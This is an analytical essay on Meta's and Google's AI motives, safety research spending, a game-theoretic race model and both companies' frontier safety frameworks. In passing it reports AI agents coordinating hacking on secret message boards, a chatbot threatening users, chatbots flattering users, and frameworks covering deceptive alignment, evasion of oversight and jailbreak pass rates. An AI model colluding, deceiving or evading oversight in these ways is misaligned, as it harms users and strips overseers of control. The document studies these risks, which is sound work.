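He had argued for years that a language model can't reach human-level intelligence by predicting text, because text leaves out most of what people learn from seeing and moving. His alternative is a world model, which predicts how a situation will change so that a machine can compare the results of different actions before acting. In his designs, the system predicts an abstract description of the next part of a video rather than every pixel, so it can ignore unpredictable details such as the movement of each leaf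 on a tree.

LeCun was blunter in an interview with the Financial Times in January 2026. He said that the Llama 4 test results had been "fudged a little bit" and that Zuckerberg had lost confidence in everyone involved. He called Wang inexperienced in research and said of his own position, "You don't tell a researcher what to do." He had reasons to be harsh, since he was promoting a new company and had lost influence at Meta, but his complaint about researchers being told what to do matches how the new labs work.

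He and Zuckerberg both say they want machines at least as capable as people, so his departure doesn't show that Meta gave up on general intelligence. They disagree about how to build such machines. In Meta's *Third Quarter 2026 Results Conference Call* (2026), Zuckerberg told investors that Meta could build superintelligence "through scaling", meaning by training ever larger models. Scaling also produces an assistant Meta can sell now, while world models may take many years to produce one.

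A company that mainly wanted general intelligence would have a good reason to fund both approaches, in case scaling failed. Meta could have afforded to do so: LeCun's new company raised about $1 billion in March 2026, less than 1% of what Meta plans to spend on long-lived assets this year. Meta did keep some protection against that failure by retaining FAIR. But cutting back the laboratory while spending so much on scaling suggests that Meta valued speed and near-term products more than a second way to reach general intelligence.

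### What the new labs have made

The Muse agent can keep working after its user closes the app. It fills in forms, tracks refunds and books travel, but needs approval for important actions such as making purchases and sending emails, according to RTTNews' *Meta Launches Personal AI Agent Muse In UK* (2026). Zuckerberg told investors that more than a quarter of Muse's North American users have shopped with it, spending over $200 per purchase on average. Muse's growth will depend on whether people trust it with their credit cards, according to Expansión's *Meta quiere que Muse haga tus compras* (2026).

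Muse Wonder was Meta's first model to come close to the leaders. Wonder Full scored 56 on Artificial Analysis's index in October, compared with 58 for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5. In Meta's own tests, it beat Opus and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on several coding and agent tasks, but the outside score is better evidence. The model is a large improvement on Meta's 2025 models, which The Business Times said "fell flat".

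Meta also tested how well Wonder's abilities carried over to unfamiliar work. Its researchers gave Wonder Full and Spark 1.3 two sets of tasks, one they had focused on in the later stages of training and one they hadn't, and let each model use different amounts of computing power for its answers. Both models improved on unfamiliar tasks as they improved on familiar ones, but Wonder Full did better on the unfamiliar tasks than the pattern in Spark's results would predict. Meta attributes this to Wonder Full's larger underlying model. The result would be useful both to researchers pursuing general intelligence and to the makers of a personal agent, who can't list in advance everything its users will want.

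Zuckerberg said that Meta already earns several hundred dollars a year from its apps for each American who uses Muse, and that he expects Muse's fees and subscriptions to bring in more. That is ambitious, because if Meta took 3% of each purchase, a user would have to spend $10,000 a year through Muse to bring in $300. At present, if a quarter of 10 million users each spent $200 a month, the same fee would raise $180 million a year, less than a tenth of a percent of Meta's revenue. Meta will probably need higher fees or many subscribers.

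Muse could also support the advertising business. RTTNews reports that Meta doesn't share Muse conversations with its ad systems, but Zuckerberg told investors that users would be able to connect the two if they wanted better recommendations and ads. His reason for selling Wonder to other companies was that training costs the same however many people use the model, so Meta wants as many profitable uses for it as possible. Meta has also begun testing how well Wonder can improve the ad and recommendation systems by itself.

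### General intelligence, consumer products or both?

Wang's conflict with Meta's product managers is the best evidence that Meta sometimes puts general models ahead of its products. The New York Times reported in December 2025 that two senior executives, Chris Cox and Andrew Bosworth, wanted his team to use Facebook and Instagram data to train a model that would improve the feeds and ads. Wang argued that Meta should first catch up with OpenAI and Google. The labs later released a general model, Muse Spark, so he seems to have won at least part of the argument. However, the account relied on unnamed employees, and a product company might also decide it needed a good model before it could build good products.

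| Marker | FAIR, 2013 to 2022 | Superintelligence Labs, since 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Researchers set their own priorities | To a large extent | Less, with most effort on one series of models |
| Research computing goes to work no product needs | Some, including game-playing programs | Unknown |
| The laboratory publishes its main results | Yes, usually with code | Not the weights of its best models |
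| The company tolerates losses without product duties | Partly, since Schroepfer wanted useful results eventually | No, the labs build Muse |
| The laboratory hires from remote fields | Some, including protein science | Mostly from rival AI laboratories |
| Products give way when the aims conflict | No known case | Perhaps, in Wang's dispute |

The invented estimates used earlier for the chance of seeing products give way were 0.1 under a product aim and 0.6 under an AGI aim. If Meta needed to catch up for the sake of its products, 0.3 is fairer than 0.1, and the ratio falls from 6 to 2. The labs' product duties are slight evidence against an AGI aim, with the same ratio of 0.5 to 0.55 used for DeepMind since 2023. Starting from even odds, these two ratios give an AGI aim a probability of about 65%, which is a little higher than for DeepMind but far from certain.

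The rebuilding therefore looks like a turn towards both. Meta gave up much of FAIR's open-ended research and put the money into general models that it could use in a product within months. The product may also help the research. An ninh Thủ đô's *Giám đốc AI của Meta cảnh báo* reports that Wang wrote in November 2026 that AI still mostly lacks data, practical experience and trial and error, rather than reasoning ability. An agent that runs errands for millions of people could supply some of that, at least from users who let Meta train on their conversations.

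Zuckerberg says that Meta is already working on models larger than Wonder, and on smaller ones that will match it at lower cost. So far, he says, people use Muse more when it runs on a more intelligent model, so larger models serve both the consumer business and the pursuit of superintelligence. If the small models turn out to be good enough for shopping and email, the consumer business will have less use for the next large one, and Meta will have to find other customers for it or pay for it as a step towards superintelligence.

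## How do these motives change the incentive to spend on safety?

A company that wants better products has reason to fix the faults its customers notice. One that wants AGI has more reason to study how people could lose control of a powerful system, but if it wants to build AGI first, it also has more reason to hurry. Neither aim leads a company to account for all the harm a disaster would do, because most of that harm would fall on outsiders.

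Safety work here means research and precautions against serious accidents and misuse, such as testing whether a model could help someone make a biological weapon. It takes up researchers and chips that could be used to improve a product, and it can delay a release.

### Three commercial reasons for safety research

*Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies* (Delaney, Guest and Williams, 2024) considers three reasons a profit-seeking company would pay for safety research: reputation, regulation and usefulness.

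A company with a good reputation for safety should find it easier to attract customers and researchers, and a serious accident could drive both away. Microsoft's reputation suffered when its Bing chatbot sent users threatening messages soon after launch.

Regulation gives companies a reason to do research that helps them comply with the law. If a regulator wants to know how a model reached a decision, the developer needs tools for finding out. But regulation can also discourage research. Evidence that a model can deceive people may lead to stricter rules, and a court may be more likely to find a company negligent if its own researchers had documented the danger.

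Some safety research also makes a model more useful. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people rate a model's answers, and the developer trains the model to give answers more like the ones they rate highly. Researchers first developed the method for safety, but it also made models much better at doing what users ask. Other safety research may make a model less useful by limiting tendencies it needs for its work. An AI system that manages a supply chain has to plan far ahead and pursue its goals persistently, and researchers worry that the same tendencies could lead a more capable system to seek power.

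Delaney and colleagues leave out the values of a company's leaders and staff. They note that reducing large-scale risks was an important motive for all the founders of Anthropic, DeepMind and OpenAI, but they weren't sure which research those values would favour. They also thought the companies might become more interested in profit as the sums at stake grew.

### What each aim predicts

A product company should spend most on faults that drive customers away. Suppose a fault in an assistant makes 1% of its 10 million users leave, and each user is worth $300 a year. Fixing it would save $30 million a year. Now suppose the same assistant has a 1 in 10,000 chance each year of causing a disaster that would cost the company $200 billion. The expected loss is $20 million a year, two-thirds as much. But the company can see the first loss in its usage figures within weeks, while the second probably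 won't appear in any figures until the disaster happens. A manager will therefore find it much easier to get money to prevent the first.

A product company also has little reason to study a harm that doesn't reduce its revenue. An assistant that people find hard to put down may be bad for them, but it gives an advertising company more time to show ads.

A company aiming at AGI expects to build systems that can do things its own staff can't easily check, so it should fund research into overseeing and controlling them even if no current product needs it. It also has a selfish reason, since an AGI it can't control is of little use to it. But a rival might build AGI first while its researchers spend time on precautions.

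AI agents are making these predictions harder to tell apart. If an agent buys something its user didn't ask for, the customer is annoyed, and the company has also had a small case of loss of control. A company with either aim would pay for research to prevent this.

### What the companies publish

Delaney and colleagues counted 80 papers on safe AI development that Anthropic, DeepMind and OpenAI published between January 2022 and July 2024. The table lists the main categories and Delaney and colleagues' view of the commercial case for each.

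| Research | Share of papers | Commercial case |
|---|---|---|
| Using human feedback better | 39% | Makes models more helpful and less offensive |
| Interpretability (finding out how a model works inside) | 24% | Indirect, though it may help with design and hiring |
| Robustness to unusual or hostile inputs | 13% | Lets customers use AI where mistakes are costly |
| Tests for dangerous abilities | 11% | Helps to satisfy regulators |
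| Power-seeking | 4% | Weak, and may limit what a model can do |
| Fundamentally safer kinds of AI | 3% | Weak for present products |
| Deliberately flawed models, built for study | 1% | Weak, and may alarm the public |
| Risks from AI systems interacting | 0% | Mixed, since agents must work together but blame is hard to assign |

The large share of research on human feedback fits the product aim, but it could also fit the AGI aim, because some of that research is about how people could supervise systems that know more than they do. Delaney and colleagues expected companies to prefer methods that were ready to use over speculative ones such as debate, in which two AI systems criticise each other's arguments before a human judge. Heavy spending on speculative methods would therefore be better evidence of concern about AGI. Interpretability has a weaker commercial case, and Anthropic wrote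 most of the papers on it, perhaps because of its history and values.

The count of zero for interacting systems overstates how neglected the subject was. DeepMind had published Melting Pot, a set of tests of how AI agents cooperate, but it fell outside the search, partly because of the titles used. The subject has since become more urgent. Platformer's *Superintelligence is a dragon*, a column by the technology journalist Casey Newton, mentions that OpenAI's agents used secret message boards in 2026 to coordinate their hacking.

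Delaney and colleagues left Meta out because they were studying what were arguably the three leading developers. They also left out papers Google Brain published before it merged with DeepMind. Their count is now out of date, since it ended two years before Meta launched the Muse agent.

A later count, *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (Strauss, Moure and colleagues, 2025), includes Meta. It covers 9,439 papers on generative AI from January 2020 to March 2025, written at Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and six American universities. It classes 1,178 of them, with help from a language model, as research on safety or reliability. When credit for jointly written papers is divided, such research makes up 16% of the companies' output and 12% of the universities'.

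Companies therefore published a larger share of safety research than universities did, but they concentrated on training and testing models before release. Only 4% of their papers, and 6% of the universities', dealt with areas such as medicine, finance, misinformation and persuasion, where Strauss and colleagues saw high risks once people were using the models.

The detailed figures fit the prediction about visible faults quite well. About 1.6% of the companies' papers dealt with inaccuracy, such as invented facts and coding errors, twice the universities' share. Only 0.5% dealt with misinformation and spam, about a third of the universities' share. Customers soon notice code that doesn't run, but the victims of a spam campaign may never have used the model that generated the spam.

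Commercial motives explain the neglect of persuasion and addiction less well. The companies published about six papers on flattery, persuasion and similar behaviour, none of them on addiction or people forming relationships with AI. But those papers made up 0.4% of the companies' output, the same share as at the universities. Strauss and colleagues blame both commercial incentives and a philosophy that prioritises unlikely but catastrophic risks. If they are right about the philosophy, some of the focus on alignment (getting a model to act as people intend) comes from belief rather than the pursuit of profit.

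Neither study measures spending. A paper can require anything from a laptop to thousands of chips, and companies have reason to keep their defences against hackers secret. The 2025 figures are also of little use for judging Meta. Google accounts for 63% of the companies' papers and Meta for only 4%, partly because Strauss and colleagues didn't collect papers directly from Meta's website. Their count also ends before Meta founded its Superintelligence Labs.

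### A model of the race

Competition can make every developer less careful, even if none of them wants a disaster. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) shows this with a simple model in which $n$ teams race to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a random capability $c$ between 0 and $\mu$, and chooses a safety level $s$ from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest $c - s$ wins, so precautions slow a team down. The winner's AI causes a disaster with probability $1 - s$.

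Each team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0, whoever causes it. It values a rival's success at $1 - e$, where $e$ is its enmity towards the rival. A team doesn't mind who wins if $e$ is 0, and considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster if $e$ is 1. Winning depends mostly on skill when $\mu$ is large, but a team can gain a lot by cutting corners when $\mu$ is small.

Armstrong and colleagues look for a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices from which no team can gain by changing only its own. Suppose first that nobody knows how capable any team is, including their own. All the teams then choose the same $s$, and each has a $1/n$ chance of winning. A team that lowers its safety by a tiny amount $\varepsilon$ raises its chance of winning by $\varepsilon/\mu$. Winning is worth $s$ to it, and losing to an equally careful rival is worth $s(1-e)$, so it gains $se$ by winning. But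 it would have won anyway with probability $1/n$, and in that case it has made a disaster more likely by $\varepsilon$. Setting the gain equal to the cost gives

$$\frac{se}{\mu} = \frac{1}{n}, \quad \text{so} \quad s = \frac{\mu}{en}.$$

The chance of disaster is $1 - \mu/(en)$. If $\mu$ is at least $en$, the teams take full precautions and the chance is zero.

Information about rivals' capabilities makes the race more dangerous. When a team knows only its own capability, it skimps on safety if it is weak, because it probably can't win otherwise. When everyone knows everyone's capability, the second-best team knows how far behind it is. If the leader is ahead by $\Delta$ and chooses safety $s$, the second team must lower its own safety to $s - \Delta$ to catch up. Catching up is worth $s - \Delta$ to the second team, and staying behind is worth $s(1-e)$. Catching up is therefore no better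 than staying behind if $\Delta$ is at least $es$, so the leader can stay in front with a safety level of $\Delta/e$, which means it has to take large risks when its lead is small.

This table gives the chance of disaster from the three sets of formulas in the paper, with $\mu = 2$.

| Teams | Enmity | Nobody knows any capability | Each knows its own | Everyone knows all |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
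| 2 | 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 20% | 44% | 45% |
| 5 | 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

More teams and more enmity increase the danger in these cases. But extra teams can reduce the danger when skill matters much more than cutting corners and each team knows only its own capability, because the winner is less likely to be a weak team taking risks. Today's companies can see roughly how close their rivals are from public rankings such as Artificial Analysis's index, so the last column is probably the closest to their situation.

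The model represents the motives behind the spending with $e$. A product company that loses to a rival still has its other products, and Google would even profit from a win by Anthropic through its stake in that company, which suggests a moderate $e$. For a founder who wants AGI, $e$ depends on whether he also wants to own it. If he would be happy to see anybody build it safely, his $e$ is close to 0 and he has no reason to skimp on safety, but it is close to 1 if he must be first. Page's reported defence of digital life might fit a low $e$, though somebody who sees digital minds as humanity's natural successors may also regard fewer outcomes as disasters. Brin's memo about a final race and Kavukcuoglu's aim of reaching AGI first suggest a higher $e$.

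In Meta's August essay, Zuckerberg wrote that he didn't understand why anyone who expected AI to eliminate most jobs, and much of humanity's relevance, would rush to build it. One answer from the race model is that rushing can be rational even for someone who fears the result, if they expect a rival to build it anyway and think the rival's success would be nearly as bad as a disaster.

The percentages in the table are only illustrations, since nobody has measured $\mu$ or $e$ for real companies. The model also has only one race with one winner, and it leaves out customers and regulators. If customers prefer safer AI, a careful company gains money and data that help it compete, so precautions don't always slow it down. The model therefore fits a race to build the first self-improving AI better than it fits competition between shopping assistants.

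### Whether to release now or wait

In the race model, a disaster is equally bad for every team, and the model doesn't include anyone outside the race. A hypothetical release decision, with invented figures, shows what changes when outsiders bear most of the loss.

Suppose a large company has finished a model and could spend a few more months testing it. Waiting would cut the chance of a disaster by 2 percentage points. A disaster would cost the company $200 billion and outsiders $1,000 billion. Waiting also carries a 10% chance of losing a market worth $50 billion to a rival. The company's expected saving from waiting is $0.02 \times 200 = 4$ billion dollars and its expected loss is $0.1 \times 50 = 5$ billion, so it releases the model. If it also counted the cost to outsiders, the expected saving would be $0.02 \times 1{,}200 = 24$ billion dollars, well above the $5 billion loss, and it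 would wait.

A start-up has less to lose, because a company can't lose more than it is worth. The next table compares the large company with a start-up that would lose $20 billion in a disaster. Both are pursuing the same $50 billion market, so waiting costs each $5 billion.

| Losses counted | Size of loss | Saving from waiting | Cut in risk that would justify waiting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start-up's own | $20 billion | $0.4 billion | 25 points |
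| Large company's own | $200 billion | $4 billion | 2.5 points |
| Large company's and outsiders' | $1,200 billion | $24 billion | 0.4 points |

The start-up would release the model even if waiting removed 24 points of risk. An AI race between rich platform companies should therefore be safer than one between start-ups, provided the start-ups have as much to gain. If the start-up were pursuing a market of only $5 billion, waiting would cost it $0.5 billion and save it $0.4 billion, and it would be exactly as close to choosing to wait as the large company.

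Alphabet and Meta are each worth well over $1 trillion, so a disaster might cost them far more than $200 billion. But harm to users has so far cost them much less than that. Meta's settlement over teenagers' mental health led to a charge of $9.9 billion, less than its operations bring in in a month.

Two kinds of outside pressure could change the large company's decision. If courts made it pay more than 5% of outsiders' losses, its own loss would rise above $250 billion and waiting would save it money. Waiting would also save it money if an agreement or a law held back its rivals too, enough to bring its chance of losing the market below 8%. An independent board might not change the decision. Zuckerberg says that Meta's independent directors will approve the safety criteria for releases, but directors who consider only the company's interests would still compare the same $4 billion and $5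 billion.

A founder's desire for AGI can push the decision either way. Suppose he values AGI at $V$ billion dollars on top of the business, and a disaster would prevent anyone from building it. If losing the market also means losing the race and he cares only about his own company's AGI, he waits if

$$4 + 0.02V > 5 + 0.1V,$$

which is never true. The more he values AGI, the more he wants to release. If he would be equally happy with a rival's AGI, waiting puts none of $V$ at risk. The condition becomes $4 + 0.02V > 5$, and he waits if $V$ is above 50.

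Zuckerberg writes that even a two-month lead is incredibly valuable, and that holding up American releases by a month could let foreign models pull ahead. But he also writes that rivals copy innovations within months. If so, a company that falls a month behind can catch up quickly too, and it would lose some sales rather than the whole market. He does accept that a company more than a few months ahead might use the time to reduce new risks.

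### Would mass adoption show that alignment is solved?

Zuckerberg's essay also explains why he thinks Meta's plans are safe. He argues that people won't adopt personal agents they don't trust with sensitive tasks, and won't trust agents that act against their interests. So if billions of people are using and scrutinising such agents, he concludes, Meta and its rivals must have solved alignment, which he defines as making an agent share its user's goals. He thinks this should be enough to create a balance of power that keeps everyone safe.

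His claim that people won't adopt what they don't trust is doubtful, and Facebook is a counterexample. Newton describes Meta's apps as "more tolerated than they are admired" and notes that New Mexico has designated the company a public nuisance over the dangers its platforms pose to children. Billions of people use them anyway. People may also put up with an agent they half trust because it saves them time or because everyone else has one.

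Users also can't detect every way an agent might fail them. Delaney and colleagues note that chatbots often claim to share a user's opinions and are more likely to repeat common misconceptions to people who seem less educated. Such flattery probably makes a chatbot more popular. A Tech Policy Press critique of Zuckerberg's essay complains that Meta is willing to please even users with racist opinions, and doubts that any positive vision could survive this. An agent could also steer its user towards shops that pay Meta, and the user would never know about a better offer elsewhere.

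Rare failures are another problem. Suppose a billion people each give their agent ten tasks a day, and agents fail badly once in every 100,000 tasks. An average user would see one serious failure in about 27 years and would have good reason to trust the agent, yet there would be 100,000 serious failures worldwide every day. If all the agents run on the same model, one unusual event could also make millions of them fail at once. Billions of satisfied users would be good evidence that the agents handle ordinary tasks well, but only weak evidence of how they would handle a crisis that none of them had met before.

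Zuckerberg's argument is partly right, because wide use exposes faults that laboratory tests miss. Strauss and colleagues also think that testing before release isn't enough, and they want outside researchers to have access to data from models in use. But Zuckerberg plans a private mode that would hide an agent's work even from Meta. Each user would then have to scrutinise the agent alone, without the records that would show a pattern across millions of people.

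Even if mass adoption proved that alignment was solved, the proof would come too late to help with a release decision, because billions of people would already depend on the agents. An agent that serves its user faithfully can also hurt others if the user is a fraudster, which is why Zuckerberg also needs his argument about the balance of power.

### Balance of power as a safety measure

Zuckerberg's essay uses the phrase "balance of power" 23 times, by PPC Land's count. He argues that no single superintelligence could be benevolent to everyone, because people want different things. He would give everyone a superintelligent agent and let the agents check one another. In his example, if only one person had a superintelligent lawyer, that person could win an unjust case, but if everyone had one, courts would be fairer than they are now.

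The legal example works because a court has a judge and rules, and each side can answer the other before anyone goes to prison. Cybersecurity is also a reasonable case for him, since defenders can use the same model to find and repair weaknesses. Matt Lane of Fight for the Future similarly argues that shared access to open models helps protect systems such as those used for voting (Fortune, 2026).

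Biological weapons are a much harder case, because an attacker needs to succeed only once and giving everyone else the same knowledge doesn't make them immune. Zuckerberg argues that such attacks have been rare and that Meta should adjust its strategy if harmful examples begin to appear. Newton objects that this approach doesn't work for harms like an engineered pandemic, where the first example may be the catastrophe. Newton isn't quite fair to the essay, which also proposes limits on the production of dangerous materials and faster approval of new treatments. But those measures depend on governments and regulators, and would be just as useful if only a few laboratories had superintelligence.

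Newton's broader complaint is that Zuckerberg treats safety as a question of who holds power, when the more basic question is whether anybody can control the systems. (Newton discloses that his fiancé works at Anthropic, one of Meta's rivals.) Anthony Aguirre, who runs the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that wants a pause in advanced AI development, makes the same objection, asking in The Philadelphia Inquirer why Meta thinks it could control something "exponentially smarter, faster, and more capable". If nobody can control the systems, distributing more copies gives people more uncontrolled systems instead of more power. Zuckerberg would reply that agents with different goals would hold one another in check, but that fails if the agents share a fault or find it useful to cooperate.

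Other critics accept the aim of spreading power but say Meta's plan would not achieve it. Ben Goertzel, an AI researcher who has long argued for decentralised AI, calls the plan "home ownership in a company town", according to a round-up of replies that Shimabukuro compiled with an AI model's help. He argues that if every agent runs on Meta's machines under Meta's terms, Meta can change or withdraw any of them, so users have access to the system but no power over it. The objection applies less to Meta's open-weight models, which people can run elsewhere if they can afford the hardware.

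Newton points out that the essay's proposals also suit Meta's business. They include faster construction of data centres, fewer restrictions on training data, and legal protection for training one model on the outputs of another, which would help Meta learn from better models. This doesn't make the theory wrong, but the theory would be just as convenient for a company that wanted to release models quickly and widely for commercial reasons, so Zuckerberg's support for it isn't much evidence of concern about safety.

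### Computing power for self-improvement

In his last argument, Zuckerberg argues that once AI systems can improve themselves, any laboratory that doesn't let its AI direct substantial computing power towards self-improvement will fall behind. A system working on its own efficiency might get 100 times as much intelligence, or more, out of each gigawatt, so a laboratory with a small share of the world's computing power could overpower everyone else. His solution is for Meta and like-minded companies to build enough computing capacity to keep up in self-improvement while giving the "significant majority" of it to people's own goals.

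The first premise, that a lab which holds back must fall behind, holds only if self-improvement produces large gains that rivals can't quickly copy. Zuckerberg says elsewhere in the essay that rivals copy innovations within months. If so, a cautious lab could let others take the risk and then adopt what they found. He could answer that self-improvement might move too fast for that, but then people would also have less time to notice that something had gone wrong.

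Zuckerberg also assumes that rivals won't hold back. As in the race model, each laboratory hurries because it expects the others to, and an agreement that all of them kept would remove that reason to hurry. He wants laboratories to coordinate, but only after one of them sees signs of harmful behaviour. By then, that laboratory may have the most advanced system and the most to lose by stopping.

The promise to give people most of the machines doesn't guarantee them most of the effective computing power. Suppose Meta has 10 units of computing power and gives 1 to a self-improving system and 9 to its users. If the system becomes 100 times as efficient and the users' machines don't, it has the equivalent of 100 units and the users have 9. People then direct 90% of the machines but only 8% of the effective computing power. If Meta can apply the same improvement to the users' machines, the users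 have 900 units to the system's 100 and keep their majority. So the balance of power holds only if Meta can take improvements out of the system and use them elsewhere, which it can do reliably only if it controls the system.

Aligning the personal agents wouldn't settle that question. Zuckerberg writes that an AI improving itself is by definition advancing its own goals, and he accepts that those goals might not match those of many people. This system would work inside a laboratory, so billions of users wouldn't have tested it the way they would have tested their own agents. He relies on laboratories to observe the objectives of this system, the most dangerous in his plan, and their own ability to control them. On the theory above, a company aiming at AGI has reason both to fund this kind of safety research and to rush it.

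The argument also supports what Meta was already doing. Jeremy Daly, a software consultant, calls the essay "a capital expenditure plan in search of a philosophy" in *The Future is for Everyone Meta*. Fear of a rival's self-improving system, like fear of being late, could justify almost any number of data centres.

The law professor Goodman (2026), in *Zuckerberg’s AI Manifesto Lost it at Compute*, objects that whoever owns the machines would decide how to divide them between self-improvement and users. She suggests requiring owners to give customers fair access, and setting aside some capacity for universities, local governments and nonprofits. She would also make companies disclose how much computing power they control and how much of it they keep for themselves. Outsiders could then at least check whether users were getting the majority that Zuckerberg promises.

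## What have the companies done when safety cost them time or users?

Google and Meta have both held back products over safety, mostly when the people at risk were their own users. Both have also published rules on testing and releasing models that address disasters that would mainly hurt non-users, but each company decides for itself whether a risk is acceptable. Neither has announced abandoning a major model because of those rules.

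### Google before and after ChatGPT

Google had a fluent chatbot, LaMDA, in 2021 but kept it from the general public. CNBC reported in December 2022 that Pichai and Jeff Dean had defended this caution to staff, arguing that wrong answers from a chatbot could damage Google's reputation more than a start-up's.

A month later The New York Times described an internal presentation in which Google planned to "recalibrate" the risk it would accept when releasing AI. Google opened its Bard chatbot to the public that March. Chatbots still made things up, so the main change was that Google would now lose users to OpenAI if it waited.

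Google's early caution and later hurry both fit a product company protecting first its brand and then its market. Safety may not have been the main reason for the caution, because a chatbot also threatened Google's search ads. The episode is weak evidence about Google's AGI ambitions, since the company could continue its research on LaMDA without releasing it.

### Google's rules for dangerous models

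At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, Google, Meta and other developers promised governments that they would publish rules, called safety frameworks, for handling severe risks. They also promised not to develop or release a model if they couldn't keep its risks below limits they had set.

Google published its first framework a few days before the summit. The framework covered autonomy, biosecurity, cybersecurity and machine-learning research, according to AGORA, a database of AI policies (*Google DeepMind Frontier Safety Framework Version 1.0*). In February 2025 Google added deceptive alignment, in which a model only pretends to share its developers' aims (AGORA, *Google DeepMind Frontier Safety Framework Version 2.0*). In September 2025 it added harmful manipulation and gave more detail on how it decides whether a risk is acceptable (Google DeepMind, 2025).

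Google DeepMind published version 3.1 of its *Frontier Safety Framework* on 17 April 2026. The framework centres on "critical capability levels", abilities that could lead to severe harm if Google took no precautions. For each one, Google recommends how well developers should protect the model's weights, using a scale from the research organisation RAND on which a higher number means protection against more capable thieves.

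| Danger | Critical level | Recommended security |
|---|---|---|
| Chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attack | Helps people with low to medium resources enough to add harm on a severe scale | 2+ |
| Cyberattack | Helps enough with high-impact attacks to add harm on a severe scale | 2+ |
| Manipulation (exploratory) | Can systematically change beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes settings | 2+ |
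| Faster AI research | Has made AI progress substantially faster than in the past | 3 |
| Automated AI research | Can do the work of any Google team that improves AI, at similar cost | 4 |

Google runs early-warning tests before it releases a new frontier model. If the model has reached a critical level, staff must write a safety case, an evidence-backed argument that the safeguards are good enough. An internal body then decides whether to allow the release. Google doesn't name this body or set a numerical limit for acceptable risk. An outside analysis, *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, welcomed the update overall but called the new governance section thin and noted how much depends on Google's own judgement.

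Most of the safeguards apply at release. For models that can help with weapons or cyberattacks, Google needs them only before it offers the model to outsiders. For models that speed up AI research, it also needs them before high-risk use inside the company. Google can keep developing a model past any of these capability levels as long as it considers the weights secure enough.

Version 3.1 also introduced "tracked" levels for harms that are significant but not severe. One level covers models that understand their situation and can evade basic oversight well enough that Google can't rule out that they could undermine human control. When a model reaches this level, Google has to regularly assess the risk from its own use of the model and may have to add safeguards, such as monitoring the model's written reasoning.

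Google has written rules for a machine that could replace its own AI researchers, which a company interested only in better products would have little reason to do. The levels set in those rules suggest that Google takes AGI seriously, and its freedom to continue development suits a company that wants to reach AGI first. Kavukcuoglu said in November 2026 that DeepMind's models were already helping to build better ones. Google itself judges whether this has sped up progress enough to reach the level for faster AI research.

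### Meta's rules

Meta published its first framework in February 2025, nine months after Google's. The Tom's Guide article *Meta acknowledges 'critical risk' AI systems that are too dangerous to develop* reported that Meta would stop developing a model at the highest level of risk. At the next level down, it would limit access to the model within the company and not release it until safeguards had reduced the risk.

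Meta's *Advanced AI Scaling Framework* replaced those rules on 7 April 2026. The table compares the responses.

| Risk before safeguards | Present meaning | Response in 2025 | Response since April 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Critical | Continued development could substantially contribute to a catastrophe, or release would make one possible in a way that safeguards can't prevent | Stop | Develop with mitigations |
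| High | Release could substantially contribute to a catastrophe | Do not release | Deploy with mitigations |
| Moderate or lower | The model couldn't substantially contribute to one | Release | Deploy |

Meta's new wording sounds much weaker than it is. In 2025, Meta already planned to release a high-risk model once it had reduced the risk. At the critical level, it still promises to continue development only if safeguards bring the risk down to moderate or lower. But Meta now expects to carry on with safeguards, where the old wording required it to stop and then argue for restarting.

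Other changes made the rules stricter. In 2025 a model had to "uniquely enable" a catastrophe to count as high or critical risk, but now it usually needs only to contribute substantially to one. Meta also added loss of control to its list of dangers and focuses on two ways it could begin. Developers might become unable to test a model properly before release, or to monitor it afterwards.

Some of the rules could delay Meta's releases. If a model solves at least 75% of the simple hacking exercises in any category, given ten attempts at each, Meta provisionally rates it high-risk and can't release it in that form until harder tests are finished. Meta also promises to protect employees who report violations.

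The example pass marks are less demanding. On one set of questions about biological weapons, a model above moderate risk must refuse or answer safely at least 80% of the time, or at least 40% when testers use known tricks to get round its safeguards. If an attacker tries five different tricks, each with an independent 40% chance of failing, the chance that all five fail is $0.4^5$, or about 1%. One unsafe answer is far from enough to build a working weapon, and Meta may raise the pass marks for riskier models. Even so, a product that met only these minimums wouldn't stop a persistent attacker.

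Meta's chief AI officer, Alexandr Wang, is responsible for the whole process, supported by a director of alignment and risk. Either of them can approve a release. Wang also leads the laboratories trying to catch up with OpenAI and Google, so he has a strong interest in releasing models on time. At the critical level, Meta promises to secure its weights only as far as is "technically feasible and commercially practicable". That exception suits a product company, but a company racing to superintelligence might want it too.

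### What if a rival is less careful?

Google can treat a rival's weak safeguards as a reason to release its own model. If similar models are already public with few protections, it reasons, "the marginal risk added by our external deployment is likely low". It can also accept weaker security for its model weights on similar grounds. A rival's carelessness affects the precautions Google takes once a model has reached a critical level for misuse, but not whether the model has reached that level, because Google measures that against a world without generative AI.

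In an invented example, Company A releases a model that raises the yearly chance of a serious attack by 1 percentage point. Company B has an equally dangerous model, but attackers can already use A's, so releasing B's adds only 0.1 points. B accepts any increase below 0.5 points, so it releases its model. A can then argue that withdrawing its model would reduce the risk by only 0.1 points. Together, the companies have raised the risk by 1.1 points, yet neither has much reason to improve its safeguards alone.

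B is still right about its own release, because holding back would lose it customers and prevent few attacks. Google treats rivals' safeguards as one factor among several and argues that the whole industry should adopt similar protections. But until the industry does, the rule lets Google keep up with less careful competitors. The rule fits either aim, since a product company would want to keep its customers and a company pursuing AGI would want to avoid falling behind its rivals.

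Meta has no such explicit clause, but a rival's model could still affect its test results. Some of its tests, known as uplift studies, compare people attempting a task with the new model to a control group attempting it without. Meta lets the control group use existing AI models, so if a rival has already released a dangerous one, the control group will do better and Meta's model will seem to add less danger. In April 2025, OpenAI also allowed itself to adjust its requirements if a rival released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, so the idea isn't limited to advertising companies.

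### Safety reports and outside grades

Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro on 25 March 2025 and offered it free to Gemini app users within days. It published a model card, a document describing a model's abilities and risks, about three weeks after the release. The first version of the card was short, and outside experts complained that it left out safety results. Google said it delayed the card because the release was experimental, but the public could already use the model.

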